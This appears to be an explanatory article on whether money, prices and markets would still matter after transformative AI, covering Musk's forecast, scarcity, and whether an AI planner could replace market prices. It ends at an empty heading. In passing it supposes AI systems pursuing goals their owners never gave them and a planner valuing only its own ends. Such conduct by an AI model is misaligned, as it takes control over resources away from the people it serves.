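# Money, Markets and Separate Economies After Transformative AI

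## What money, prices and markets do

The economics of transformative AI is the study of what would happen to production, income and trade if AI systems could do nearly all economically valuable work, so that production no longer depended on human labour. One dispute is about money, which Elon Musk forecasts will stop mattering by 2036, while others expect the ownership of capital to matter more than ever. A related dispute is about the machine economy, meaning the production and exchange that AI systems would carry on mainly among themselves. It might stay connected to the human economy, in which people and organisations trade mainly to meet human wants, or gradually separate from it. Both disputes rest on a few ideas from ordinary economics.

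### Money

Economists usually define money by what people use it for. *Money in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), a Bank of England article, lists three functions. Money is a *store of value*, which means it keeps its worth fairly predictably until its owner spends it, as gold does but fresh food does not. It is a *unit of account*, the unit people use to state prices on menus, contracts and price labels. It is also a *medium of exchange*, which people accept because they plan to swap it for something else. In some prisoner-of-war camps during the Second World War, for example, non-smokers took cigarettes as payment because they could trade them for other things.

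One asset doesn't have to do all of this. A house stores value well, but people can't spend part of one at a shop. In Germany, an item that cost one mark in 1918 cost over 300 billion marks in 1923. Some Germans began to buy and sell in foreign currencies because the mark no longer stored value.

Most money today has no use except as money. McLeay and colleagues describe it as an IOU that everyone trusts, and in Britain at the end of 2013 bank deposits made up 97% of the money the public held. In *Money*, an explainer from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Oner and Asmundson (2018) add that people accept a government's currency partly because they owe taxes in it, so somebody will always want some.

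### Why a medium of exchange helps

Without money, people who want to trade on the spot must barter. Barter works only if each party has what the other wants, a condition that William Stanley Jevons named the "double coincidence" in *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* (1875). A hunter may have plenty of game and need ammunition, but the people who have ammunition may already have all the game they can eat.

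Starr (1972), in *The Structure of Exchange in Barter and Monetary Economies*, reduced the problem of barter to three traders and three goods. Suppose Ann has fish and wants bread, Ben has bread and wants candles, and Cleo has candles and wants fish, with each lot worth the same. No two of them can barter, because in each pair only one has what the other wants. If Ann also has a coin of the same value, she can buy the bread from Ben, Ben can buy the candles from Cleo, and Cleo can buy the fish from Ann. All three then have what they wanted, and Ann has her coin back.

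Starr proved a more general result about three conditions on exchange: every buyer pays the seller in full, nobody takes goods they have no use for, and everyone ends up with what they want. Barter can always satisfy any two of these but often not all three, whereas exchange with money can satisfy them all. If Ben takes Ann's fish only to pass it on to Cleo, the fish is serving as money. If he instead gives Ann the bread for nothing and counts on Cleo to supply him, that is credit, which Starr thought unsatisfactory in a world of "deceit, forgetfulness, and (honest) mistakes in arithmetic".

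In *Evil is the root of all money*, David Andolfatto (2012) argues that money exists because people distrust one another, not because they lack a double coincidence of wants. If Ann, Ben and Cleo could all rely on one another's promises, they would not need money. He also gives a case with only two people, whose wants match perfectly except in time: Betty can work for Adam in the morning, and Adam can work for Betty in the afternoon. If Betty doubts that Adam will turn up, Adam can hand her an asset that only he values, and she can return it in the afternoon in exchange for his work. The asset serves as money even though no third party is involved. McLeay and colleagues, crediting Kocherlakota, add that money is necessary only where nobody keeps a record of all transactions. Medieval merchants in Europe got by with less money by issuing IOUs and cancelling them against one another at fairs,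 but this worked only among people who trusted each other.

The barter story is more useful for explaining why people need money than for describing how money began. According to *The financial sector*, a chapter of CORE Econ's open-access textbook, there is a lot of evidence that barter has hardly ever been the main way people traded.

Jevons also noted that money can serve as a common measure of value without changing hands. Among 100 goods there are 4,950 possible exchange ratios (100 × 99 ÷ 2), and traders must keep all of them consistent. If one of the goods is silver and traders quote the others in it, they need only 99 ratios, and nobody has to hold any silver. Jevons observed that people in the England of his day already made most commercial payments without coin, by offsetting what they bought against what they sold, both measured in money.

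### Relative prices, markets and commands

A relative price is how much of one good a person must give up for a unit of another, whatever currency they use. If a shirt costs £20 and a loaf £2, the relative price of a shirt is ten loaves, and it stays at ten loaves even if both prices rise a hundredfold.

Producers choose how to make things according to relative prices. CORE Econ's *Technology, innovation, and costs* compares several methods of production, including one that needs 1 worker and 6 tons of coal, another that needs 4 workers and 2 tons, and a third that needs 10 workers and 1 ton. With workers at $10 each and coal at $20 a ton, these methods cost $130, $80 and $120, so a firm minimizing its costs would choose the second. If coal falls to $5 a ton, the costs become $40, $50 and $105, and the first method becomes the cheapest. Multiplying every price by a thousand would change neither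 choice, because only the ratio between the prices matters. The first method is the cheapest whenever a ton of coal costs less than three quarters as much as a worker.

Such ratios can exist without a market. Officials can decree them, or a planner can calculate them from the plan itself, and economists call the calculated ones shadow prices. A market is one way of transferring goods. CORE Econ's *Glossary* defines it by transfers that are voluntary and directly reciprocated, often between strangers, so gifts, theft and taxes don't count.

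The main alternative to markets is command. CORE Econ's *The firm and its employees* points out that the word "order" has two meanings: a customer's order is a request that the seller may refuse, while a manager's order is an instruction. Ronald Coase, who founded the economic study of the firm, wrote in 1937 that a worker who moves from one department to another goes "because he is ordered to do so" and not because relative prices have changed. He compared the firm to a small, privately owned planned economy, though some firms are large. Walmart's managers, for example, direct 2.1 million people.

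Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, said that modern industrial countries would be better called "organizational economies" than market economies. He imagined a visitor from Mars with a telescope that showed firms as green areas and trade as red lines. In CORE Econ's retelling, the visitor would report large green areas with red lines between them, rather than a red network with green spots. Allocation without prices is therefore common, and states have done it too. A document in the CIA's online reading room describes how Soviet five-year plans, which officials broke down into yearly and quarterly plans, fixed where resources went. It also notes that the United States government allocated vital materials directly during the Second World War.

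Two more terms concern who gets the income. *Capital*, or capital goods, means the durable and costly inputs to production other than labour, such as machines and buildings. It includes compute, the processing capacity that AI systems run on. *Economic rent* is how much more somebody gains from a choice than they would from their next best option, whether or not they are a landlord. Suppose a building would make a profit of $2 million a year as a warehouse and makes $10 million as a data centre. The owner's economic rent is $8 million a year. Competitors will reduce that rent if they can build more data centres, but it will last if they cannot get the chips or the electricity.

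### What transformative AI supposes

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, states the central supposition with some precision, though he calls it artificial general intelligence (AGI) and keeps "transformative AI" for something looser. In his model the amount of any kind of work is

*X = L + Q/α*

where *L* is the work that people do, *Q* is the compute that the economy devotes to the task, and *α* is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human work. Today *α* is infinite for some tasks, because no quantity of compute would do them. AGI means that *α* is finite for every task. Restrepo also supposes that total compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. It does not follow that machines will do everything, since for some tasks the compute might be worth more elsewhere.

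For example, if an hour of bookkeeping takes 50 units of compute and an hour of nursing takes 500, an economy with 10,000 units can have 200 hours of bookkeeping, 20 hours of nursing, or a mixture. Each extra hour of nursing means ten fewer hours of bookkeeping, so nursing has a relative price even though machines do all the work and there is no currency.

As of December 2026 AI agents do some skilled work unaided, but production still depends on people almost everywhere. Transformative AI remains a supposition.

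Scenarios for transformative AI differ in who controls resources, who owns the AI systems and whether those systems are aligned. In some, a single decision-maker, such as one AI system, controls all important resources. This "singleton" has nobody of comparable means to trade with and would presumably allocate resources by command, as a firm does internally. In other scenarios, many AI systems act under separate control, and exchange between them is at least possible. The systems may be property, so that whatever they earn belongs to people or companies, or they may own things themselves. Ownership matters because in Restrepo's model, which assumes competitive markets, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute, whoever they are. Finally, the systems may or may not be aligned, meaning that they act as people wish.

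None of these determines the others. For example, a company could own a thousand AI systems that all work towards a goal it never gave them, and an aligned singleton could give everyone a house without selling any.

### Four questions in one phrase

People who say "money won't matter" after transformative AI can mean quite different things. Some mean only that saving up for that time is a bad plan. It helps to separate four questions.

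Whether anything will stay scarce matters because, if nothing did, the remaining questions would hardly arise. CORE Econ defines a good as scarce if people value it and have to give something up to get more of it.

Where something is scarce, somebody still has to weigh one use of it against another, as with the nursing and the bookkeeping, and that takes relative prices. But a planner could do the weighing, using prices that no buyer ever sees.

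Traders who trust one another and keep good records can settle their accounts without exchanging currency, although they will probably still want a common unit for those accounts.

Whether the wealth people hold today will still buy anything depends on law and politics as well as economics, and on what form the wealth takes. When the German mark collapsed in 1923, savings accounts lost most of their value, but people who owned houses still had them.

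The Soviet Union shows that an economy can have prices and a currency with hardly any markets. Households earned roubles and spent them in shops at marked prices. *Price Liberalization in Russia*, an IMF paper on the early 1990s, reports that those prices barely moved for decades. Planners decided which factory received which materials, so a manager with roubles in the bank could not simply outbid another factory for steel. Although goods were scarce, prices did little to steer production.

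Russia in 1992 was nearly the reverse. In January the government freed most prices, and they began to respond to supply and demand. The rouble remained the currency, but prices rose twenty-six-fold during the year, according to *Economic Shock Therapy in Russia* (Macmillan). At that rate, 10,000 roubles saved without interest would buy in December what about 385 roubles had bought in January. Many savers could not have spent their money before it lost its value, because the Soviet government had frozen all bank deposits on 20 June 1991. One of them, Yelena Snychkova, had saved for decades for a larger flat and never got one, according to The Moscow Times' *Crisis Plan Angers Soviet Depositors*.

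Money mattered more in Russia after 1992 than it had before, but the savings most Russians had built up by then became practically worthless. The managers, former officials and financiers who gained large shares of the old state monopolies through privatisation grew very rich, as Macmillan describes.

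## Whether abundance would make money pointless

Russian savings became worthless in 1992 while goods were scarce. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, expects money to lose its importance for the opposite reason. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, that "money won't matter in 2036", because machines will by then produce so much. His argument, which appears in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), has two premises and a conclusion:

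1. People want money only for goods and services, such as food, housing, transport and entertainment.
2. Robots and AI will provide more goods and services than any human could consume.
3. People will therefore have no need for money.

Musk expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. Vast numbers of humanoid robots would also let it do physical work, creating a "quasi-infinite economy". He acknowledges that a pandemic or a world war could prevent this, that people will need money until it happens, and that electricity and chips limit AI today.

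Fredrik N. G. Andersson, an economist at Lund University in Sweden, thinks the idea deserves to be taken seriously but considers ten years very tight, partly because law and politics change more slowly than technology (Gudmundsson 2026, *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?*, "Can AI challenge the importance of money?"). The argument's premises matter more than its date, because it would be just as important if it came true in 2060.

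### Falling prices are still prices

In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, Musk also says he expects deflation, a general fall in prices, to be a bigger problem than inflation, and he proposes that governments "issue people cheques". He had explained his forecast months earlier, saying that nobody would be able to increase the money supply as fast as AI and robots increased output (Fortune, 2025).

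Suppose output rises by 1,000%, a figure Musk used in the interview, and governments double the quantity of money. There are then eleven times as many goods and twice as much money. If prices follow the ratio of money to goods, as he says they do, they fall to 2/11 of their old level. A £20 shirt then costs £3.64 and a £2 loaf costs 36p. The shirt still costs as much as ten loaves, and a shopper still has to choose between them.

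Deflation makes each unit of money more valuable, so it doesn't suggest that money is becoming pointless. In this example, £10,000 in cash would come to buy what £55,000 buys today. In October 2026, Pavithran (2026), in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*, reported a post in which Musk called saving for the distant future "pointless". That would be bad advice if prices merely fell, and it makes sense only if goods become free. Debts would also grow in real terms. A borrower who owes £200,000 owes the price of 10,000 shirts today and would owe the price of 55,000 after the fall. Fortune (2026) makes the same point about the American national debt, which Musk says only AI and robots can solve. He may still be right about the debt, because total income in the example doubles in money terms (eleven times the goods at 2/11 of the price), and the government could tax it. The debt would then be easier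 to pay because of the extra money, not because prices fell.

The Mises Institute's *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?* points out that Musk's formula omits how much money people want to hold, which also affects prices. This effect makes his two forecasts hard to combine. If everyone believed that shops would stop taking money in 2036, nobody would want to have any left at the end of 2035. People would try to spend it earlier, and those who foresaw this would try to spend theirs earlier still. Prices would then rise, however plentiful the goods were.

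### What people want money for

Besides buying the food, housing, transport and entertainment on Musk's list, people use money to compare alternatives and deal with risk, as Peter Earle points out in The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won't Make Money Obsolete*. An insurance policy, for example, has to specify a payout and a premium. Earle expects a very productive economy to need more insurance and credit, since complex systems create new risks.

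Some people also want wealth for its own sake. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, suggests that the very rich may compete more over how much they own than over what they consume. In a conversation with Trammell in June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of his wealth in Meta stock and would rather have the company build data centres than pay him dividends to spend.

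Musk's premise about what money is for holds only if "goods and services" includes insurance, influence and rank. But robots are much less likely to provide more services than anyone could want if the term is that broad, so his forecast of plenty needs a narrower meaning.

On an earlier podcast, Musk also described money as "a database for labor allocation", which would disappear once machines could meet human needs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Wages help to allocate labour, but prices also allocate land, steel and electricity, which an economy without workers would still have to divide among their uses.

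### What would stay scarce

Musk is probably right that people can have enough of many goods. Trammell imagines everyone with warehouses full of luxury cars, clothes and food, and robots that cook better than the best chefs. Anyone who likes concerts even a little would then prefer one concert ticket to another doubling of everything else. Time also limits consumption, since someone awake for 16 hours a day can't watch 17 hours of films.

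However, a country can produce more than its people could consume without each of them getting enough. Who receives the goods depends largely on who owns the machines. The investor Vinod Khosla responded to the interview by saying that money won't matter "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg reports that Khosla warned in a 2024 essay that AI could let a small elite thrive while everyone else faced economic instability. Khosla favours a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody.

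Other replies to Musk point to things that machines can't make more of, or can make only in limited amounts. Land is the usual example. Andersson told Gudmundsson that robots might build millions of homes but can't create unlimited land in central Stockholm, London or New York. Earle adds that people pay to be near other people, culture and infrastructure, so new land elsewhere is a poor substitute.

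Energy and matter are less fixed than land but still finite. Robots need metals, batteries and factories, and Andersson cites the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres will more than double their electricity use by 2030. Earle points out that energy can be cheap on average and still run short at peak hours. Compute has also stayed expensive. Patel noted that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in June 2026 than three years earlier, although the world had far more compute. He attributed this to smarter models, which make each chip more useful. This evidence comes from a period of rapid investment and doesn't settle what would happen later, but it shows that supply and price can rise together.

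Human attention is scarce because each person has only so much of it. A famous surgeon or singer can't see everyone. AI might outdo them both, and then their attention would stay valuable only if people cared that a human provided it. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, has some evidence that they do. In an experiment he described to Patel, people bid real money for an art print. When there was one copy, they valued it much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, the value of the human-made print fell a lot, while the value of the AI-made one did not change. People apparently paid for a connection with the artist as well as the picture. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas concludes that scarcity will "relocate" to goods like these.

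His experiment also bears on positional goods, which people value because others have less of them or rank below their owners, so more production can't supply them to everyone. For example, only one household can have the best view in town, however many towers are built.

Trammell describes related "contest goods", such as weapons, marketing and legal services, whose value depends on how much the other side has. Suppose two companies are in a lawsuit and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work done on the case. If each buys 100 hours, each has a 50% chance. If AI makes legal work so cheap that each buys 100,000 hours, their chances are still 50%, and each has the same reason as before to buy 1% more than its opponent. They could go on spending the same fraction of their budgets on legal work forever. But if the evidence decides the case once both sides have argued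 it thoroughly, further hours are useless and spending on them will shrink. In a war where the larger force almost always wins, spending could instead keep growing.

Well before Musk's forecast, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had written that abundance would make money obsolete after the "singularity", the point at which machine minds far surpass human ones. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money* (2012) that at least three things would keep their economic value: land on Earth, influence over public policy, and "intelligent matter", meaning brains and anything else that can think. He argued that if people can become more intelligent by adding such matter to themselves, some will want it without limit, and any finite supply will be too small.

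Hibbard's argument requires only a few people to have unlimited wants. It also implies, though he did not say so, that bread will have a cost as long as somebody will pay for more intelligence, even if everyone has had enough bread. This is because the energy that runs a bakery could run a mind instead. The cost may be tiny compared with what people can afford.

Influence over policy is a weaker example. It will always be scarce, but laws can forbid people to sell it, as they do with votes. Andersson says scarcity means only that somebody has to decide who gets what. A city could allocate its hundred best flats by lottery, waiting list or official decision. Earle, who prefers prices, objects that queues and quotas hide scarcity without removing it. A lottery would also give some flats to people who want them less than the losers do. If the city let the winners trade their flats, a market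 with prices would soon form.

Andersson compares Musk with Karl Marx, who also expected markets and money to eventually lose their function. Marx thought this required common ownership of the means of production, whereas Musk expects private companies to bring it about by making enough for everybody.

### How much people would spend on land

How important scarce things would become depends on how readily people accept machine-made goods in their place. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*, *s*. If land becomes 1% more expensive relative to machine-made goods, people buy about 2% more machine-made goods for each unit of land when *s* is 2, but only about 0.5% more when *s* is 0.5.

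Suppose people spend £9 on machine-made goods for every £1 on land. Machines then produce 1,000 times as much, the amount of land does not change, and *s* stays constant. For people to be willing to buy all the new goods, the price of machine-made goods relative to land has to be multiplied by 1,000^(−1/*s*). There are 1,000 times as many of them, so the ratio of spending on machine-made goods to spending on land is multiplied by

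1,000 × 1,000^(−1/*s*) = 1,000^(1 − 1/*s*)

| *s* | Spending on machine-made goods per £1 spent on land | Land's share of spending | Machine-made goods that a plot of land buys, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £0.009 | about 99% | 1,000,000 times as many |
| 1 | £9 | 10% | 1,000 times as many |
| 2 | about £285 | about 0.35% | about 32 times as many |

Land becomes more expensive relative to machine-made goods in every row. People still have things to pay for whether *s* is 0.5 or 2. At 0.5, the economy becomes something like a property market in which other goods are nearly free, and prices matter mainly for deciding who lives where. At 2, people spend nearly everything on machine-made goods, so those prices matter most to them.

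Musk's premise is at the extreme low end of this range. If people had more machine-made goods than they could consume, one more would be worth nothing to them, and they would spend all their money on land and whatever else machines could not supply. Money would therefore still be very useful under the abundance he describes, even though no one would need it to buy bread.

Nobody knows what *s* would be. Imas told Patel that economists lack data even on how consumers' demand responds to prices today. Patel contrasted coal with food. As coal became cheaper in Britain some 200 years ago, people used so much more that their total spending on it rose, whereas people stop eating once they have had enough. Trammell notes that farmers have developed ever less land-intensive methods, which suggests that *s* is higher over long periods than over short ones. But such methods don't help someone who wants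 to live in central Tokyo.

### Goods nobody has invented yet

The land example assumes that machines will make a thousand times as many of the same goods. Trammell thinks this assumption is where such reasoning usually goes wrong. In the Forethought essay he imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They know that people can have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and that a song takes as much singing as it ever did. So they predict that as production grows, people will eventually spend nearly all their income on songs. A thousand years later, people spend almost none of their income on songs. They buy cars and smartphones, which no quantity of horses could have replaced.

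He also gives the modern example of soft drinks. Their supply per American has multiplied over the past century, and the Coca-Cola Company has been free to limit the supply of its original drink. Yet that drink's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, because other companies invented new drinks instead of just making endless quantities of the old ones.

In an earlier talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines that every Mongol has a million horses. A middle-ranking Mongol would then have no more status than a middle-ranking American, and Trammell thinks the Mongol would still be worse off. This is his reply to the objection that a Mongol with a million horses would be content because he would outrank everybody else.

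If he is right, any list of what will be scarce after transformative AI is probably missing the most important items. Land and human attention may matter less than they seem to now, because intelligent machines could invent things that people would rather have. This would also weaken Musk's forecast, because people who have enough of every existing good can still want a new one, which will be scarce until machines can make it in quantity.

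Trammell doesn't regard this as certain. He grants that even an enormous effort might fail to produce entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi. In August 2026 he estimated about a 1 in 3 chance that some good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or "the human touch", would permanently hold back economic growth. The Mongolian example also supports his case better than land would, because a car replaces a horse without needing one, whereas most new goods still take up space.

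### What could become free

These objections don't rule out a more modest version of Musk's forecast, in which basic needs become free at the point of use while other things still have prices.

Spending can stay constant even as the number of free goods grows without end. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, models an endless series of goods, each of which gets cheaper until it is free. Good *n* costs *n* − *t* at date *t*, until it becomes free at date *n*. At date 10, all goods up to number 10 are free, good 10.5 costs 0.5 and good 11 costs 1. With the budget and tastes that Trammell assumes, people spend all their money on goods between 10 and 11. By date 11 those are free too, and people spend the same budget on goods between 11 and 12.

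Books already work a little like this. As Trammell observes, anyone with an internet connection can read the *Canterbury Tales* for free, but people still spend money on new books.

Food could also become free. A £2 loaf whose price halves every year would cost about a fifth of a penny after ten years, and a shop might then lose more by taking payment than by giving the bread away. Governments could also pay for food. If feeding one person costs £3,000 a year, feeding a country of 70 million costs £210 billion. If machines cut that cost 1,000-fold, it would fall to £210 million, or £3 per person, which a very small tax would cover. Khosla's qualification applies here, because somebody would still have to agree to levy the tax. The universal high income that Musk himself proposes would work differently, since governments would pay it in money and people would choose what to buy.

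Housing is harder to make free, because only part of its cost is construction. If a £300,000 house is £150,000 of construction and £150,000 of land, the same 1,000-fold saving cuts the construction cost to £150, but the buyer still has to pay £150,000 for the land. A government could give everyone a good house where land is cheap, but it couldn't give everyone a house by the sea, so people who wanted one would still have a use for money.

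## Whether an AI planner could replace market prices

If energy, compute and houses by the sea stay scarce after transformative AI, society will still need a way to allocate them. A government, a company or a singleton could do this with a central plan instead of a market. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether such a plan could work for a whole economy. They call this the socialist calculation debate because the planner they had in mind was a socialist state, but most of the arguments apply to anyone who controls all the factories and materials.

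### Why Mises thought planning impossible

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He granted that a socialist state could have money. If the state gave everyone coupons for consumer goods, people would trade them, perhaps at a rate of one cigar for five cigarettes. But the state would own all the machines, land and ore, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices.

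Mises thought that without market prices, planners could not compare different ways of making things. His main example is a new railway, which would make transport cheaper but take labour, iron, coal and machines to build. A planner can list what the railway would save and use up, but can't subtract tons of iron from hours of work. Market prices turn both lists into sums of money, so anyone can see which is larger.

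Some socialists proposed counting everything in hours of labour instead of money prices. Mises objected that if two goods each took ten hours of work in total, but one used twice as much of a scarce raw material, labour accounts would treat them as equally costly. An AI planner that counted only compute would make the same mistake by ignoring differences in energy use.

Mises argued that large companies do not refute him, because although their departments pass goods to one another without a market, their accounts rely on prices from the market outside. Walmart, for example, knows what a lorry costs because other firms buy lorries too. A planner who ran only part of the economy could copy prices from the rest, provided AI buyers had not distorted them, but one who ran the whole economy would have no outside prices to copy.

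### Lange's trial and error

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). He agreed that planners need prices but denied that they need a market in machines. A planning board could announce a price for every resource and instruct factory managers to follow fixed rules, such as using the cheapest method at those prices. The board would raise the price of any resource that ran short and lower the price of any that lay partly unused. Lange thought markets find prices in much the same way.

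The board would not need to know every factory's methods beforehand, because it would learn what it needed from the managers' responses. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, say that under certain conditions a board can get enough information from such procedures to make an efficient plan. One condition is that the board already knows what society wants.

Soviet planners did not adjust prices by trial and error as Lange had proposed, so the Soviet Union's failure is weak evidence against his scheme. By 1967 Lange thought trial and error was out of date. According to Mises Wire's *Allende’s Central Planning Machine*, he wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

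### A plan that produces its own prices

Suppose an AI planner has 100 units of energy and 150 units of compute, and can make two goods. Each unit of good *a* is worth 3 and takes 1 unit of energy and 2 of compute. Each unit of good *b* is worth 2 and takes 1 unit of energy and 1 of compute. The planner wants to make 3*a* + 2*b* as large as possible, subject to

*a* + *b* ≤ 100 (energy)

2*a* + *b* ≤ 150 (compute)

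If the planner makes only *a*, it runs out of compute after 75 units, worth 225. If it makes only *b*, it runs out of energy after 100 units, worth 200. The best plan is to make 50 of each, which uses up both resources and is worth 250.

With one more unit of energy, the best plan would be 49 of *a* and 52 of *b*, worth 251. With one more unit of compute instead, it would be 51 of *a* and 49 of *b*, also worth 251. One more unit of either resource would raise the value of the best plan by 1, so each has a shadow price of 1.

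Suppose somebody invents a good that takes 1 unit of energy and 3 of compute. Making one leaves 99 units of energy and 147 of compute for the old goods. The best use of these is 48 of *a* and 51 of *b*, worth 246, which is 4 less than before. The planner should therefore make the new good only if it is worth more than 4. The planner could have found this number without drawing up a new plan, by adding the shadow prices of 1 unit of energy and 3 units of compute.

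Shadow prices change when supplies change a lot. If the planner had more than 150 units of energy, it would make only *b*, and compute would be the only limit. More energy would then be worth nothing, and the shadow price of compute would double to 2, because another unit of compute would allow another unit of *b*, which is worth 2.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) credits the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich with showing that planners can treat production as a problem of this kind and use the resulting numbers as accounting prices.

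Lange's board could find the same prices without knowing how to make either good. If it charged 0.5 for energy and 1 for compute, *a* would cost 2.5 and *b* 1.5. Both would make a profit, so managers would ask for more energy and compute than there was. If the board charged 1.5 for energy, both goods would lose money and managers would make neither. If both resources cost 1, each good would break even. But managers would break even however much they made, so they would have no reason to make 50 of a good rather than 10, and in this example the board would also have to tell them how much to make. In factories where costs rise with output, prices alone can determine how much managers make.

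Even Hayek, the best-known critic of central planning, accepted that a planner would use prices. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he wrote that a single mind with all the facts would still have to attach a number to each scarce resource, or else reconsider the whole plan every time something small changed. Mises came close to the same idea when he allowed that planners might value a resource by working out what people would lose without it, which is nearly the definition of a shadow price. But he denied that planners could express such values in a common unit.

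In the example they can, because the numbers 3 and 2 put both goods on one scale. Those numbers could come from a consumer market like the one Mises described, if people there exchanged two units of *a* for three of *b*. So a planner that knows its supplies, its methods of production and the value of its products can make the comparison that Mises thought impossible. In his postscript to Mises's article, *Why a Socialist Economy is "Impossible"*, Salerno insists that the impossibility is literal and doesn't depend on planners lacking dispersed knowledge. The example counts against that view, but it doesn't show whether a real planner could know so much.

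The planner's prices also differ from market prices in that nobody has to pay them. A singleton could use shadow prices for everything it did without having a currency.

Some organisations already use prices like this. The Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, used to hold auctions in which students bid play money for places on courses. The economist Eric Budish helped to replace the auction with a system in which students report how much they want each course. Software gives them nearly equal budgets of play money and searches for prices at which the timetables they would choose fit the places available. Popular courses end up with high prices, so a student who gets one has less to spend on others. The system still needs prices and information from students about what they want, even though students no longer bid.

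### How hard the computing is

A plan for a whole economy has many more goods than two, and producers use up many of those goods in making others. For example, suppose it takes 0.2 chips to produce a unit of energy and 0.5 units of energy to produce a chip. If people want 85 units of energy and 10 chips for their own use, the economy has to produce 100 units of energy and 30 chips. Of these, 15 units of energy go into making chips, and 20 chips go into producing energy. Economists write this as

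*x* = *Ax* + *d*

where *d* is what people want for final use, *x* is total output, and *A* is a table of how much of each good it takes to make a unit of every other.

Computers solve such equations quickly. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) reassessed the debate in the light of modern computing. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) found that ordinary hardware could easily plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. In 2026 Fernández Salguero ran ninety rounds of calculation on a table of 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. A detailed plan would be much larger. Samothrakis points out that choosing among 1,000 goods in ten qualities for each of 100,000 people means choosing a billion numbers, but he says that even opponents of planning now accept that computation shouldn't be an obstacle.

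Albert and Hahnel also regard the computing problem as solved. They add that the old debate assumed that the planning board knew every resource, every method of production and what society wanted, and that everyone would carry out its instructions. A faster computer doesn't give the board that knowledge or make people follow its instructions.

### What a planner would have to know

The planner in the two-good example needs the correct figure for how much compute each unit of *a* takes, which is 2 units. Suppose it uses 1.5 instead. It will then plan to make 100 of *a* and none of *b*, for a total value of 300. When the factories try to carry out this plan, compute runs out after 75 units of *a*, worth 225, and 25 units of energy go unused. This is a tenth less than the 250 that was possible, and the loss comes entirely from the wrong figure, since the planner's arithmetic was correct.

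Hayek thought that planners would always be short of such facts. Much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is about "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship has a half-empty hold. These facts change from day to day, and the people on the spot know them. Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning people can use it but can't easily put it into words, as when a cook can tell that dough is ready but can't explain how.

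Hayek admitted that the people on the spot don't know enough either, since they can't see what is happening elsewhere. He thought they could get the information they lacked from prices. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin goes up. Users of tin then economise, and some switch to substitutes, whose prices also go up. Hardly any of these people need to know why tin became scarce.

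Several economists have complained that believers in computer planning answer an easier question than Hayek's. In *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (2014), Jesús Huerta de Soto, a Spanish economist of the Austrian school, says that equilibrium models make planning look like an algebra problem because they assume that all the information is available and unchanging. Fritz Machlup, quoted in *Oskar Lange a „konkurenciu generujúce riešenie“* (2014), thought planners had conceded that they need prices but still had to explain how they could ever get the relevant data.

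AI weakens part of Hayek's case. He argued that local knowledge could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. An AI planner would not have to rely on statistics, because it could read every delivery record and sensor and place a copy of itself in every warehouse. Each copy would know as much about its warehouse as any human manager there.

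People's wants are harder to observe. Samothrakis calls this objection "still very valid" but thinks it matters little for basic needs, because most people want food, shelter, electricity and health care, and their habits change slowly enough for machine learning to predict. He proposes to plan only these goods and leave the rest to the market.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, stresses a different part of Hayek's argument. He wrote in Project Syndicate in 2023 that markets create information as well as use it, and that Hayek cared most about how an economy adapts to change. People in 1990 could not have said how much they would pay for a smartphone. Firms had to build one and offer it for sale to find out. An AI planner could run experiments too, but it would have to decide which inventions to try, and a single planner might reject an idea that one investor among thousands would have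 backed.

### Whether people would tell the planner the truth

Even if a factory manager knows how much compute good *a* takes, the manager may not report it truthfully. Suppose the true figure is 2 and the manager reports 2.5, to have some to spare. The planner will order about 33 units of *a* and 67 of *b*, worth about 233 instead of 250. The factory will then have nearly 17 units of compute left over, which the manager can use for something else or keep in case of a bad month.

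This problem would disappear if the managers were AI systems that shared the planner's goals or had merged with it into one agent, but not if they had different owners or goals of their own. A planner could also inspect the factories. In one of Fernández Salguero's tests, simulated agents exaggerated their needs by 15% to 140%, and an audit with penalties left them worse off on average than if they had told the truth. But he points out that the penalties were severe and nobody in the test could corrupt the audit.

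The planner's motives also matter. Acemoglu cites the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information to prevent the famine and used that information to take as much grain as he could. In the two-good plan, whoever decides that *a* is worth 3 and *b* is worth 2 decides what the economy makes. A planner that cared only about *a* would produce 75 units of it and no *b*, and its calculations would be just as correct. Better AI would make such a planner more effective, which is a reason to worry about central planning even if it works.

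### How AI could move decisions to the centre

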